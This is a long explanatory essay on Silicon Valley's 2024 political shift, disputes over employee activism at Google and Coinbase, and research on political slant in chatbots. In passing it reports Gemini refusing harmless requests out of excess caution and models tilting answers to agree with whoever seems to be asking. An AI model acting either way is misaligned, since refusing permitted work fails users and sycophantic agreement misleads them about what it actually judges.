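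Three months after the order, Andreessen wasn't very alarmed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), recorded that January, he called its direct commands "quite benign" and said officials had discussed much worse. He worried that about 15 agencies could now claim some authority over AI, without clear limits. This objection is reasonable, because uncertainty over who regulates a startup can hurt it even before any rule binds it. But it is much milder than his later claim that the election was existential for AI, a change of mind he attributes to a meeting.

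### The White House meeting

According to Andreessen, Biden officials told him and Horowitz in the spring of 2024 that a few large companies would dominate AI, under close government control. TechCrunch (2024) quoted his claim that the officials said outright, "don't fund AI startups". When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked him in November what one does after a meeting like that, he replied, "You endorse Donald Trump," in a clip that Power Line's *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024) reproduced.

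Telling investors to stay out of a legal market would be an extraordinary step for a government, and Andreessen's firm had a lot to lose, having backed Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the chatbot maker Character.AI. But TechCrunch noted that nobody else knew which officials he had met or how they remembered the conversation.

Horowitz had told a milder version in the July podcast. He said White House officials were convinced that startups wouldn't be important, because only a few companies would be able to build big models. This was a forecast about costs that many people in the industry shared. Both versions may be true, since an official who believed the forecast might well have advised against funding startups. But the podcast came within months of the meeting, and its whole purpose was to justify the endorsement, so it is odd that Horowitz told the milder version first if officials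 had given an instruction.

No official who was at the meeting seems to have given a public account of it. The closest to a reply is *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI. Klein raised Andreessen's criticism and summed up the administration's defence, which was that it had done very little to hold the technology back and that everything was voluntary, although the reporting duties were compulsory. Buchanan answered that a government should understand a technology before acting on it, and that his team had built institutions for its successors to use. He didn't address the meeting in that exchange. *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*, from All Global News, reported that OpenAI's chief executive rejected the story, but his company would clearly have benefited from the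 alleged plan and had a strong reason to deny it.

The administration's public position was close to the opposite of what Andreessen describes. In January 2024 the White House (2024) held a meeting on competition in AI, where participants worried about a few companies controlling chips, computing power and data. It described its policy as creating "opportunities for small businesses and new entrants". The U.S. government repeated that aim in a January 2025 order, though Andreessen's story was public by then. Officials may also say something different in private. The meeting's guest list gives some support to Andreessen's wider complaint, since it consisted largely of academics and antitrust campaigners, with one person from Yelp and no venture investors.

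In March 2026 Sacks revived the story by replying "True" to a clip of Andreessen and adding that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy project. Pirate Wires had looked up 35 former Biden staffers who dealt with AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, while some had joined AI companies. Sacks's agreement adds little evidence about the meeting, since there is no sign that he attended.

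### What others gave as their reasons

Musk's quarrel with Biden began earlier, over cars. According to Fortune (2024), he accused the administration of bias after it left Tesla out of a 2021 White House event on electric vehicles, and he thought its policy favoured rivals with unionised workers, such as General Motors. In November 2023 he said he had voted for Biden in 2020 but couldn't see himself doing so again. Opposition to AI regulation probably didn't motivate him, since he had signed the pause letter eight months earlier.

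Sacks mostly gave reasons that any Republican might have given, citing the economy, the war in Ukraine, the border and the prosecutions of Trump in his June 2024 endorsement. Thiel had already backed Trump in 2016, and in the 1990s he had co-written *The Diversity Myth*, an attack on campus multiculturalism. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen recalled that Thiel was appalled when Meta's lawyers told him that being gay made him count as diverse under a Nasdaq rule calling for diverse boards.

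Zuckerberg endorsed nobody in 2024. In May 2023 the White House left him out of a meeting with AI chief executives, which an official said was for companies "currently leading in the space" (Fortune, 2023). In August 2024 he complained in a letter to Congress that Biden officials had pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid. He made his most visible changes at the company after Trump won.

Investors who stayed with the Democrats also cited business interests. Members of VCs for Kamala signed a pledge in which they described themselves as pro-business and in favour of technological progress, but said their industry would collapse without democracy and trustworthy institutions. Fortune described Trump's new backers as willing to look past his attempt to overturn the 2020 election. Both groups wanted a government good for startups, but they disagreed about how much that attempt should matter.

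### Which explanation fits?

Financial interest explains much of this support. By 2024 regulators were pursuing crypto companies, the president's budget included the minimum tax, and Andreessen and Horowitz had large investments in crypto and AI. Sacks's list of Trump supporters, posted the day after their endorsement, included Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run a cryptocurrency exchange. Financial interest also explains why employees did not follow their bosses. An engineer with $3 million in shares would not have owed the minimum tax and had no investment fund to protect.

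Financial self-interest explains the choices of other rich people less well. Moskovitz and Hoffman, the Valley's largest donors to Democrats, would have faced the same tax, and the investors who backed Harris also make their money from startups. Perhaps those with no crypto holdings had less to fear from Gensler, but nobody seems to have compared the two groups' portfolios.

Dislike of regulation is too old and too widespread to explain a change in 2024 on its own. Most founders in the 2017 survey already disliked regulation and had backed Clinton anyway. Andreessen published an essay against AI regulation in June 2023, about a year before the meeting. His attitude can explain why a few government actions affected him so strongly, because he already expected the worst from regulators. Those who shared it but didn't switch to Trump presumably cared more about other things, as founders had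 in 2017.

The same evidence supports an argument that founders didn't really shift, because they always wanted light regulation, which the Democrats provided under Clinton and later stopped providing. Andreessen partly agrees. When the Hoover interviewer asked how a loyal Democrat had come to support Trump, he began with "things changed". The argument may partly explain founders' views on business, but it doesn't explain why technology and finance billionaires as a group favoured Democrats in 2020 and Republicans in 2024. Andreessen's own opinions also changed, if he spent six years rebuilding them.

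Of the explanations for the shift, a reaction against employees and the press fits the timing least well. Andreessen dates the trouble to 2013, yet he supported Clinton in 2016 and did not endorse Trump until 2024. Founders across the industry also hired from the same universities and dealt with the same reporters, and most did not switch. The Little Tech Agenda doesn't mention the subject, but that is weak evidence against this explanation because it was a lobbying document. Conflict with employees and the press probably weakened Andreessen's old loyalty to the Democrats, and the policy disputes then gave him a reason to act.

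He thinks most people didn't move because they were conforming. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that high-status people "just go along" with whatever others like them believe. Dissenters, he said, found each other by testing jokes at dinner parties, then talked in encrypted group chats with disappearing messages. Judging by the county's election results, his account doesn't fit most employees. It may better fit the top few thousand founders, executives and investors. He was mainly talking about them, though he admitted he had no figures. If he is right about them, some of the people who endorsed Trump in July 2024 were probably going along with their friends too.

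### Opportunism and access

Opportunism may explain some of the support for Trump, though it fits Zuckerberg, who waited for the election result, much better than Thiel or Musk. The endorsements came close together. Musk announced his on July 13, the day a gunman wounded Trump, and Andreessen and Horowitz followed three days later. Sacks wrote "Come on in, the water's warm" under his list. Biden was trailing in the polls and had not yet withdrawn, so anyone who wanted influence with the next president had a reason to hurry. Opportunism also explains why employees didn't join in, since they gain nothing from a president's gratitude. But Thiel backed Trump in 2016, when most people expected him to lose, and Musk had ruled out voting for Biden months before the July endorsements.

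Techdirt argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access and used policy complaints as a cover. On the podcast, Horowitz said they had tried and failed to meet Biden, while Andreessen described a three-hour dinner with Trump about ten days earlier. The dinner took place around the time they published their promise to judge politicians regardless of party. The investor Jason Calacanis said his peers were so upset with the Biden administration "because Biden didn't return their calls." He added that he was describing their thinking and not necessarily his own.

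Horowitz said, though, that they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so they had hardly been shut out. Access is also difficult to separate from policy, because investors mostly seek meetings to change policy.

In June 2026, Trump's government made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of another, which went well beyond the reporting duties in Biden's order. Techdirt found no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump. That casts some doubt on the idea that government control of AI was their decisive issue, but the evidence is only partial, because they had other reasons for backing him and he had rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's own 2026 order on advanced AI includes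 some tasks similar to those in Biden's.

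## Did progressive self-criticism hold tech companies back?

Google lost a Pentagon contract in 2018 because of progressive self-criticism, which probably also helped delay its chatbot over the next few years. There is little good evidence that such criticism made technology companies less successful in general. The term refers to employees and managers judging their own company by progressive standards, for example on bias, military work or staff diversity. People who think this does harm can plausibly explain how, but each case they cite has other explanations. The companies that reject such criticism do not lead the field in AI either. Anthropic, which has close ties to effective altruism, was at or near the top of the rankings in November 2026.

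### How self-criticism could slow a company

The claim is mostly about power inside companies. A technology company succeeds by hiring the best people and releasing good products before its rivals do. Critics argue that a small group of employees can obstruct both, because managers fear being accused of racism or warmongering more than releasing a product late.

Employees sometimes veto a project. Quillette's *Deprograming Patriotism* (2025) blames Google's chief executive for giving in to a "mob" of employees who opposed a military contract in 2018. In 2019, Thiel attacked Google in the New York Times, arguing that it could not serve a global market without taking sides between rival countries. In *The Technological Republic*, Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska go further, arguing that Silicon Valley's engineers have a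 duty to help defend the country that made their companies possible.

Internal reviewers and fear of scandal can also delay a product. In *The Origins of Wokeness* (2025), Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham offers a theory of how a few people could gain so much influence. He accepts that racism is a real problem, and defines wokeness as "an aggressively performative focus on social justice". He thinks organisations without a powerful leader copy whatever others treat as best practice. When somebody announces a new kind of impropriety, such an organisation, in his view, can't take the time to check whether the charge is sound, because it may already be guilty.

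In a September 2020 post, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued that social activism destroys value at most companies by distracting and dividing employees. He gave Google and Facebook as examples.

Karp and Zamiska add that leaders lose faith in their own work. Many won't state a belief, they write, "for fear that they will be punished in the contemporary public sphere", and end up unsure whether they have any. Zuckerberg made a related complaint to Joe Rogan in January 2025. Fortune's *Zuckerberg says most companies need more ‘masculine energy’* (2025) quotes him regretting the rise of "culturally neutered" companies and praising cultures that celebrate aggression "a bit more". Hinchliffe and Ajemian (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says corporate America needs more ‘masculine energy’*, replied that men run 89% of Fortune 500 companies. Zuckerberg's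 complaint was about how companies behave rather than who runs them, and neither side offered evidence that aggressive companies make better products.

Karp and Zamiska blame the market as well as progressives, arguing that it has drawn talent and money into shopping, advertising and photo-sharing. The economist Arnold Kling, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade*, compared their book to a 1985 professor's lament about materialistic students. If engineers build trivial products because those products are profitable, activist employees aren't the cause. Palantir sells software to military and intelligence agencies, so its executives gain when the industry treats that work as honourable. But according to Quillette, Karp has given large sums to the Democratic Party and voted against Trump, so he and Zamiska aren't simply speaking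 for the right.

### Project Maven

The clearest case of an employee veto is Google's decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed the 18-month contract in September 2017. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud division, told staff that the contract would lapse the following March with no follow-on, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then announced seven principles for its AI work, and the company promised not to build AI for weapons.

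Hardly anyone disputes that the protest caused the decision. In *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Castelino (2018) describes the decision as a response to the protest. In *Valley Pique*, a conservative review of Karp and Zamiska's book, Anderson writes that Google "caved" and notes that the left-wing magazine Jacobin celebrated a "victory against U.S. militarism".

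The cost to Google is harder to establish. Executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.1% of the parent company's 2022 revenue of nearly $283 billion. But the protest also made Google wary of other defence work while Greene's division was pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. The total loss was therefore larger than one contract, though nobody seems to have estimated it. It is not obvious how giving up work on drone footage would have slowed Google's work on chatbots.

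Google also had business reasons to give way. It had mostly avoided military work before 2017, and losing a $9 million contract was a small sacrifice to keep engineers who could easily find other jobs.

Thiel also saw an inconsistency, writing that Google had recently opened an AI laboratory in Beijing without protest even though China expects civilian research to be shared with its army. The inconsistency was smaller than he suggested, because Google employees protested in the same period against the company's work with the Chinese government on censored search results, according to the Washington Examiner.

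Supporters of the protest can say that it exposed things employees had good reason to know. Employees who distrusted management's account of the project were right. According to The Intercept, Google had tried to conceal its role by working through a contractor in Virginia, and its executives had played down how large the work might become.

By 2026 such protests had lost most of their force. When news leaked that Google would let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000. Google went ahead anyway (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). It had already removed the weapons pledge from its website in February 2025. A former employee who resigned over Maven said protests had become less effective because layoffs had weakened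 the staff and Google had shut down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that people once used to organise. Google also had more to fear from refusing, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic rejected similar terms.

The critics of 2026 could also point to a specific fault in Google's contract, which states that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said the contract also obliges Google to remove technical safeguards that block any lawful use the government wants.

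### Why Google held back its chatbot

Critics have a stronger case with LaMDA, a chatbot that Google built well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* traces it to a side project that engineer Daniel De Freitas began around the time of the Maven protest. By 2020 his team wanted to release the chatbot, then called Meena, at least to a limited group. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project.

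Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern chatbots, joined the project and kept pressing for a release. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but would not promise to make the chatbot public. They left in late 2021 to found the startup Character. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022, then dropped the idea after its engineer Blake Lemoine caused an internal controversy by concluding that LaMDA was sentient. ChatGPT came out that November.

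Google announced its principles after the Maven protest, and two years later its executives cited them when they turned down what might have been the first popular chatbot. No other case connects employee activism so directly to a delayed product. *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), written by former employees after Gemini's image errors, argues that Google squandered its lead in AI by giving in to an activist faction. It says engineers had to list the "DEI impact" of even the smallest software fixes.

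But "safety and fairness" covers much more than progressive politics. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, a failure any company would want to avoid. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use. The Lemoine affair, which stopped the 2022 release, was an argument about machine consciousness, not race or gender.

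Google also had far more to lose than a startup. Most of its revenue came from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links. Current and former employees said executives worried about the risk to search advertising as well as to the company's reputation. A tool that summarised material from millions of websites could also have worsened Google's long-running disputes with publishers, who depend on it for visitors.

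Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, has given a different explanation. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little after it published the transformer research in 2017. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that he also called Google "too scared" to show chatbots to people, because they "say dumb things". This supports the critics' claim that Google was afraid, but a company could fear embarrassment over silly answers without any pressure from activists. Brin may not want to blame his employees in public, but underinvestment would have slowed Google whatever its staff believed.

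Praveen Seshadri, an engineer who left Google in early 2023, blamed its problems on money and bureaucracy. He wrote that advertising profits had grown every year, "hiding all other sins", and that employees were trapped in a maze of approvals (Fortune, 2023). An approval process can delay a product for months even if no one involved has a political motive.

Two comparisons help separate these explanations. OpenAI initially held GPT-2 back from the public, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language. So the company that eventually beat Google had shown the same kind of caution, even though it had no search business to protect. De Freitas and Shazeer, after leaving Google and its reviewers, released a chatbot through Character in 2022 that imitated famous figures such as Socrates, but it did not match ChatGPT's success. The comparison is loose because Character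 had much less money and computing power than Google, but it suggests that removing the reviewers would not have been enough.

Google also relaxed its rules quickly once it had a competitor. It announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a meeting at which Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers that products might no longer need to score 99% on fairness and that 80% or 85% might be enough, though child safety stayed at 100%. If managers could lower the standard in one meeting, they could presumably have lowered it in 2020 if they had wanted a chatbot badly enough. The principles probably contributed to the delay, but mainly while delay suited the business.

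### What the internal critics got right

Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru suggests that activist employees did not run the company. Gebru was co-leading the ethical AI team when she wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind LaMDA. In December 2020 Google forced her out after a long disagreement over the paper's release, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. More than 2,600 employees signed a petition in protest, but she did not return. In the same year, Google's managers had also refused to release a chatbot. The influence of progressive employees would hardly explain forcing out a researcher who was warning about such chatbots, but a wish to avoid all publicity about them, good or bad, might well explain both decisions.

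Many of the faults that cautious employees had feared appeared as soon as the companies unveiled their products. Google's and Microsoft's chatbot previews in February 2023 both contained factual errors, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations after its chatbot disturbed some users. Fortune (2023) reported that Google employees used an internal forum to call the Bard announcement rushed and botched. These critics wanted the product to work, and their complaint was not political.

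Google says LaMDA became safer and more accurate over the years it was held back, so the delay had some benefit, though perhaps not enough to justify it. ChatGPT made mistakes too, and hundreds of millions of people used it anyway. The internal critics were right about the errors, but they and their managers seem to have overestimated how much users would mind.

### Coinbase's ban on workplace politics

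At an internal question-and-answer session in June 2020, Armstrong would not immediately commit Coinbase to endorsing Black Lives Matter. Axios' *The new guinea pig in the Silicon Valley culture war* (2020) reported that three months later he announced the company would avoid causes unrelated to its mission and offered severance to anyone who disagreed. Facebook had limited employees' political comments the week before that announcement, but Quartz judged that Armstrong went several steps further.

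Shen (2020) reported that by October 8 about 60 people, or 5% of Coinbase's staff, had accepted packages worth four to six months' pay. Some talks were still going on, and Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase to Lose Dozens of Staffers Over Ban on Politicking* (2020) cited a source who said about 8% had expressed interest. Those figures imply that Coinbase had about 1,200 employees and that nearly 100 of them considered leaving. According to CoinDesk, Armstrong said most of those who left were not from under-represented minorities.

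A 5% departure rate is lower than the public outcry might have suggested, but it doesn't measure how many employees objected. People with savings and other offers could afford to leave on principle, while those on work visas or with families to support may have stayed despite objecting.

A year later Armstrong called the policy "one of the most positive changes I've made at Coinbase" in a thread preserved by Upcarta. He wrote that the company was more united and had hired talented people who were tired of politics elsewhere. He was not a neutral judge of his own policy. The recruiting advantage is plausible, but it depends on other companies still allowing politics at work.

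Coinbase's results can't show whether he was right, because they depend mostly on the price of cryptocurrency. The company earned billions of dollars in the boom that followed the ban. By the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with Coinbase Founder and CEO Brian Armstrong*, about a year after the peak, it was losing money and laying people off, and its shares had fallen 85%, though its workplace policy had not changed.

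According to PYMNTS, Armstrong complained in 2022 that growing companies slow down as "vetocracies emerge", meaning that too many people can block a decision. Coinbase's workforce had been growing by about 200% a year for 18 months, so most employees must have joined after the ban. A fast-growing company that had banned politics at work had therefore developed the same problem that critics attribute to activists at Google, which is many times larger.

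Internal conflict also continued. In June 2022 an anonymous petition called for the removal of three Coinbase executives, partly over a marketplace for digital collectibles that had attracted few users. Armstrong had promised in 2020 that employees could safely disagree about the work. He replied to the petitioners that people with no confidence in the company's leaders should "quit and find a company to work at that you believe in!" (Fortune, 2022).

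### Hiring and the retreat from DEI

Some critics also argue that diversity programmes lower the quality of the people a company hires. Graham reasons that a company can't maximise two things at once unless they are identical, and that any effort towards proportional representation must therefore reduce quality.

The logic holds only for a company that already hires the best people available. Suppose an employer fills ten jobs from 100 applicants and ranks them perfectly. Any quota that changes its choices then makes them worse, or at best no better. But if the employer recruits from only five universities, searching more widely can improve both the quality and the diversity of its staff. Armstrong seems to have thought so, and he kept several practices that other companies call DEI. In the post in which he rejected activism at work, he also promised to consider diverse candidates for senior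 jobs, use structured interviews and search widely for applicants.

Progressive self-criticism may also have taken a harmful form. Shaun Maguire, a former partner at Google Ventures, Google's investment arm, told Block and Reingold that about 20 of its 80 employees threatened to quit unless it hired two more women as general partners, one of them within six months. He said the chief executive gave in and hired someone unqualified. Google Ventures called his account "baseless and factually inaccurate". Maguire had been promised a promotion to the same rank, so he has a personal stake in the story. He also left in 2019, before the decisions about LaMDA, so he can't have witnessed them.

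Companies have been retreating from these practices for several years. Graham believes wokeness peaked in 2020 or 2021 and names Armstrong as the first chief executive to reject it openly. In April 2024 Pichai told Google's staff to put the mission first, and Roberts (2024) described Google as Coinbase's "most unlikely imitator". Meta scrapped its DEI initiatives in January 2025, the same week as Zuckerberg's interview with Rogan, according to Creative Collaboration's *Mark Zuckerberg wants more 'masculine energy' in corporate America* (2025). Trump returned to office days later, so Meta had a political reason to act then, whether or not the programmes had hurt its products.

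Research hasn't settled whether progressive self-criticism held tech companies back. There seems to be no study that compares how fast similar companies release products, or how much they earn, before and after they restrict politics at work. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 44 people who had organised workers at 28 US workplaces. Many had organised because of layoffs, pay and benefits, and they described insecure jobs and retaliation. The researchers found volunteers through activist networks. They had no comparison group and did not measure company performance, so the study cannot estimate how organising affected it. Three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, and they left out some results that employers might use against unions.

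Sum and colleagues cite earlier research in which social and ethical activism strongly predicted whether tech workers organised unions. That gives employers a reason to discourage political activity at work even if it wastes no time. Most founders in the 2017 survey wanted unions to have less influence.

### Do less self-critical companies build better AI?

Comparing AI developers is another way to examine the claim, because they compete to make the same product but have very different attitudes to self-criticism. The research group Epoch AI compares their models by merging many tests into a single scale, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares them in its Intelligence Index.

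Anthropic did best in November 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's scale, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 65 and ranked Astra second. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, it gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 but did not score the more capable Full version.

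| Developer | Attitude to self-criticism | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded over safety concerns; close ties to effective altruism | First on Artificial Analysis' index; joint first on Epoch's scale |
| OpenAI | Once cautious about releases; leaders and staff now divided over AI laws | Second on Artificial Analysis' index; joint first on Epoch's scale |
| Google | Gave way to staff in 2018, overruled them in 2026 | Among the strongest public models, with Gemini 4 |
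| Meta | Dropped DEI programmes in January 2025 | 21 points behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index |
| xAI | Owned by Musk, a leading critic of "woke" AI | Outside the top two on Artificial Analysis' index |

These rankings are evidence against a broad version of the claim, that moral doubts about its own product are enough to make a company lose. Few companies have worried about their own technology as publicly as Anthropic. But its doubts are mostly about catastrophe, not race or gender, so its success is weak evidence about DEI. Anthropic might also have advanced faster without those doubts.

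Google fell behind in 2022 but later returned to the leading group, and there is more than one possible explanation for its recovery. Critics could attribute it to looser fairness rules and quieter employees. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, gave some of the credit to the founders. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming", and reports that the founders' return had helped secure the resources to train very large models. This is consistent with Graham's view that companies need a powerful leader, though Meta fits that view less well because Zuckerberg has been in charge throughout.

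Five companies are too few to settle the question. Suppose Meta and xAI, the two whose leaders are most hostile to progressive culture, took the bottom two places in every ranking. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so chance alone would put that pair at the bottom one time in ten. Researchers usually want a chance of one in twenty or less before they take a pattern seriously, and they would also have to allow for differences between the companies in money, computing power, research talent and age.

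A company's commercial position may also affect how much self-criticism it tolerates. Google was rich enough to sustain long reviews and internal arguments for years. A company falling behind may cut diversity programmes to look decisive. Meta released Muse Wonder 21 months after cutting its programmes, and nobody knows how the model would have ranked if Meta had kept them.

Employees' politics vary much less between companies than the companies' rankings do. Even at Musk's companies, workers donated overwhelmingly to Democrats in 2024. If liberal staff were enough to hold a company back, they should have held back all the leading developers. Companies differ in how much influence managers allow these employees, but outsiders can rarely observe that. Google's internal reviews of LaMDA from 2020 to 2022 would be better evidence than any ranking, because they would show which objections reached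 executives and which they acted on.

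## Are AI models "woke", and what has the government done about it?

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers when people asked for images of historical figures. Gizmodo (2024) reported that it also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Critics of "woke" AI have cited the episode ever since. They are right that most leading chatbots lean left by default, but the size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask, and a developer can shift it with a few sentences of instructions. The federal government has responded by setting conditions on the models it buys, though its main purchasing agency dropped most of the disputed wording in October 2026.

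Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people only three weeks after launching it. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a football player may not want only one ethnicity, but it had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

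Raghavan did not explain what the tuning involved, but the likely mechanism is a hidden instruction. A chatbot often rewrites a user's request before passing it to a separate image model, in this case Imagen 2. If the chatbot has instructions to specify a mix of ethnicities, it may change "a German soldier in 1943" to "a Black German soldier in 1943". Users published what they said were Gemini's instructions to do this, though Google did not confirm them. The aim was probably to correct an older fault, since image models trained on pictures from the web tend to draw white men when someone asks for a chief executive.

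Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reported that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a well-meant but clumsy attempt at variety. Both may be right, because engineers can mean well in a company where nobody wants to propose exceptions to a diversity rule. But a tester who typed "Viking" would have found the fault in minutes, so Google probably rushed the launch, whatever its employees' politics.

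### How slant gets into a model

If a hidden instruction caused the Gemini pictures, they are weak evidence of what the underlying model had learned. Political slant in a chatbot's written answers can come from several sources, some of which nobody chose.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If that text contains more liberal than conservative writing on a subject, the model's answers will tend to sound liberal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research that found that both the training data and the language of the question affected models' answers.

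Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters may favour answers that match their own politics, or follow company guidelines on which answers to favour. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. They found that models trained on human ratings gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated people than models without that training did.

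Developers can also train models directly for political balance. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic rewards its model Claude for traits that include answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

Slant can also come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. This is the easiest source to change because it does not require retraining. Anthropic found that its system prompt could substantially change political answers, though not reliably. Models that search the web can pick up a slant from the pages they find.

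### Questionnaires, readers and paired prompts

The oldest way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a questionnaire. The best known, the Political Compass Test, uses agreement or disagreement with 62 statements to place the model on an economic axis and a social axis. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), lists several studies that found major chatbots to be economically left and socially libertarian. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, all of which leaned left on all three of its questionnaires.

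In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) criticised most such studies for forcing the model to choose one of the listed answers. When they removed that requirement, models often answered differently. The results also changed with the wording of the instruction to choose and with small paraphrases of the statements. People rarely use chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so even a stable score might not predict what users see.

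Later research supports the objection. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) concluded that a single pass through the Political Compass Test is unreliable, partly because only 18 questions determine the economic score. Changing only the language of the test could move a model to a noticeably different position. Some models also favour an answer because of its place in the list, and the review cites work from 2024 in which correcting for this could make the answers statistically random.

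The 2026 audit also found that models' answers shifted a great deal when the prompt presented the questioner as a conservative Republican. Chatbots tend to agree with whoever seems to be asking, and they may respond to a political questionnaire as if it came from a liberal academic. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from this tendency to agree.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used readers' judgements instead of questionnaires in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had about 10,000 Americans compare the answers, which produced some 180,000 judgements. For 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats saw one too, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan grievance. When the researchers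 instructed the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted.

Readers' perceptions are limited evidence, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone with a false belief. But this method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, and it doesn't force the model to pick a side. About a year after the Gemini pictures, readers rated Google's models the closest to neutral and OpenAI's the most left-leaning.

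Researchers use paired prompts to ask a model for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, then compare the results. A tester might ask for a defence of the Democrats' health policy and then of the Republicans'. If the model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it scores badly. Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics, in late 2025. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for its Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

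Anthropic had a motive to look neutral because, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, it published the results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". It also used Claude to grade the answers. But two competitors scored slightly above Claude, and Anthropic released the prompts so that others could repeat the test. It also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted polite answers that failed to do what the user had asked.

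OpenAI used a related design in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model then graded the answers for faults such as expressing personal political opinions or amplifying the user's anger. Bias was low on neutral prompts, moderate on charged ones, and highest on charged liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'.

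OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. Most conversations with a chatbot aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. If one response in 100 were political, up to one in 100 of those could show bias. The company left web search out of the evaluation.

| Design | Study | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
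| Questionnaires | *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* | 6 models, 30,990 responses | All six lean left |
| Readers' ratings | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | 24 models, 30 questions, about 10,000 people | Readers in both parties see a left slant |
| Paired prompts | Anthropic | 6 models, 1,350 pairs | Even-handedness from 66% to 97% |
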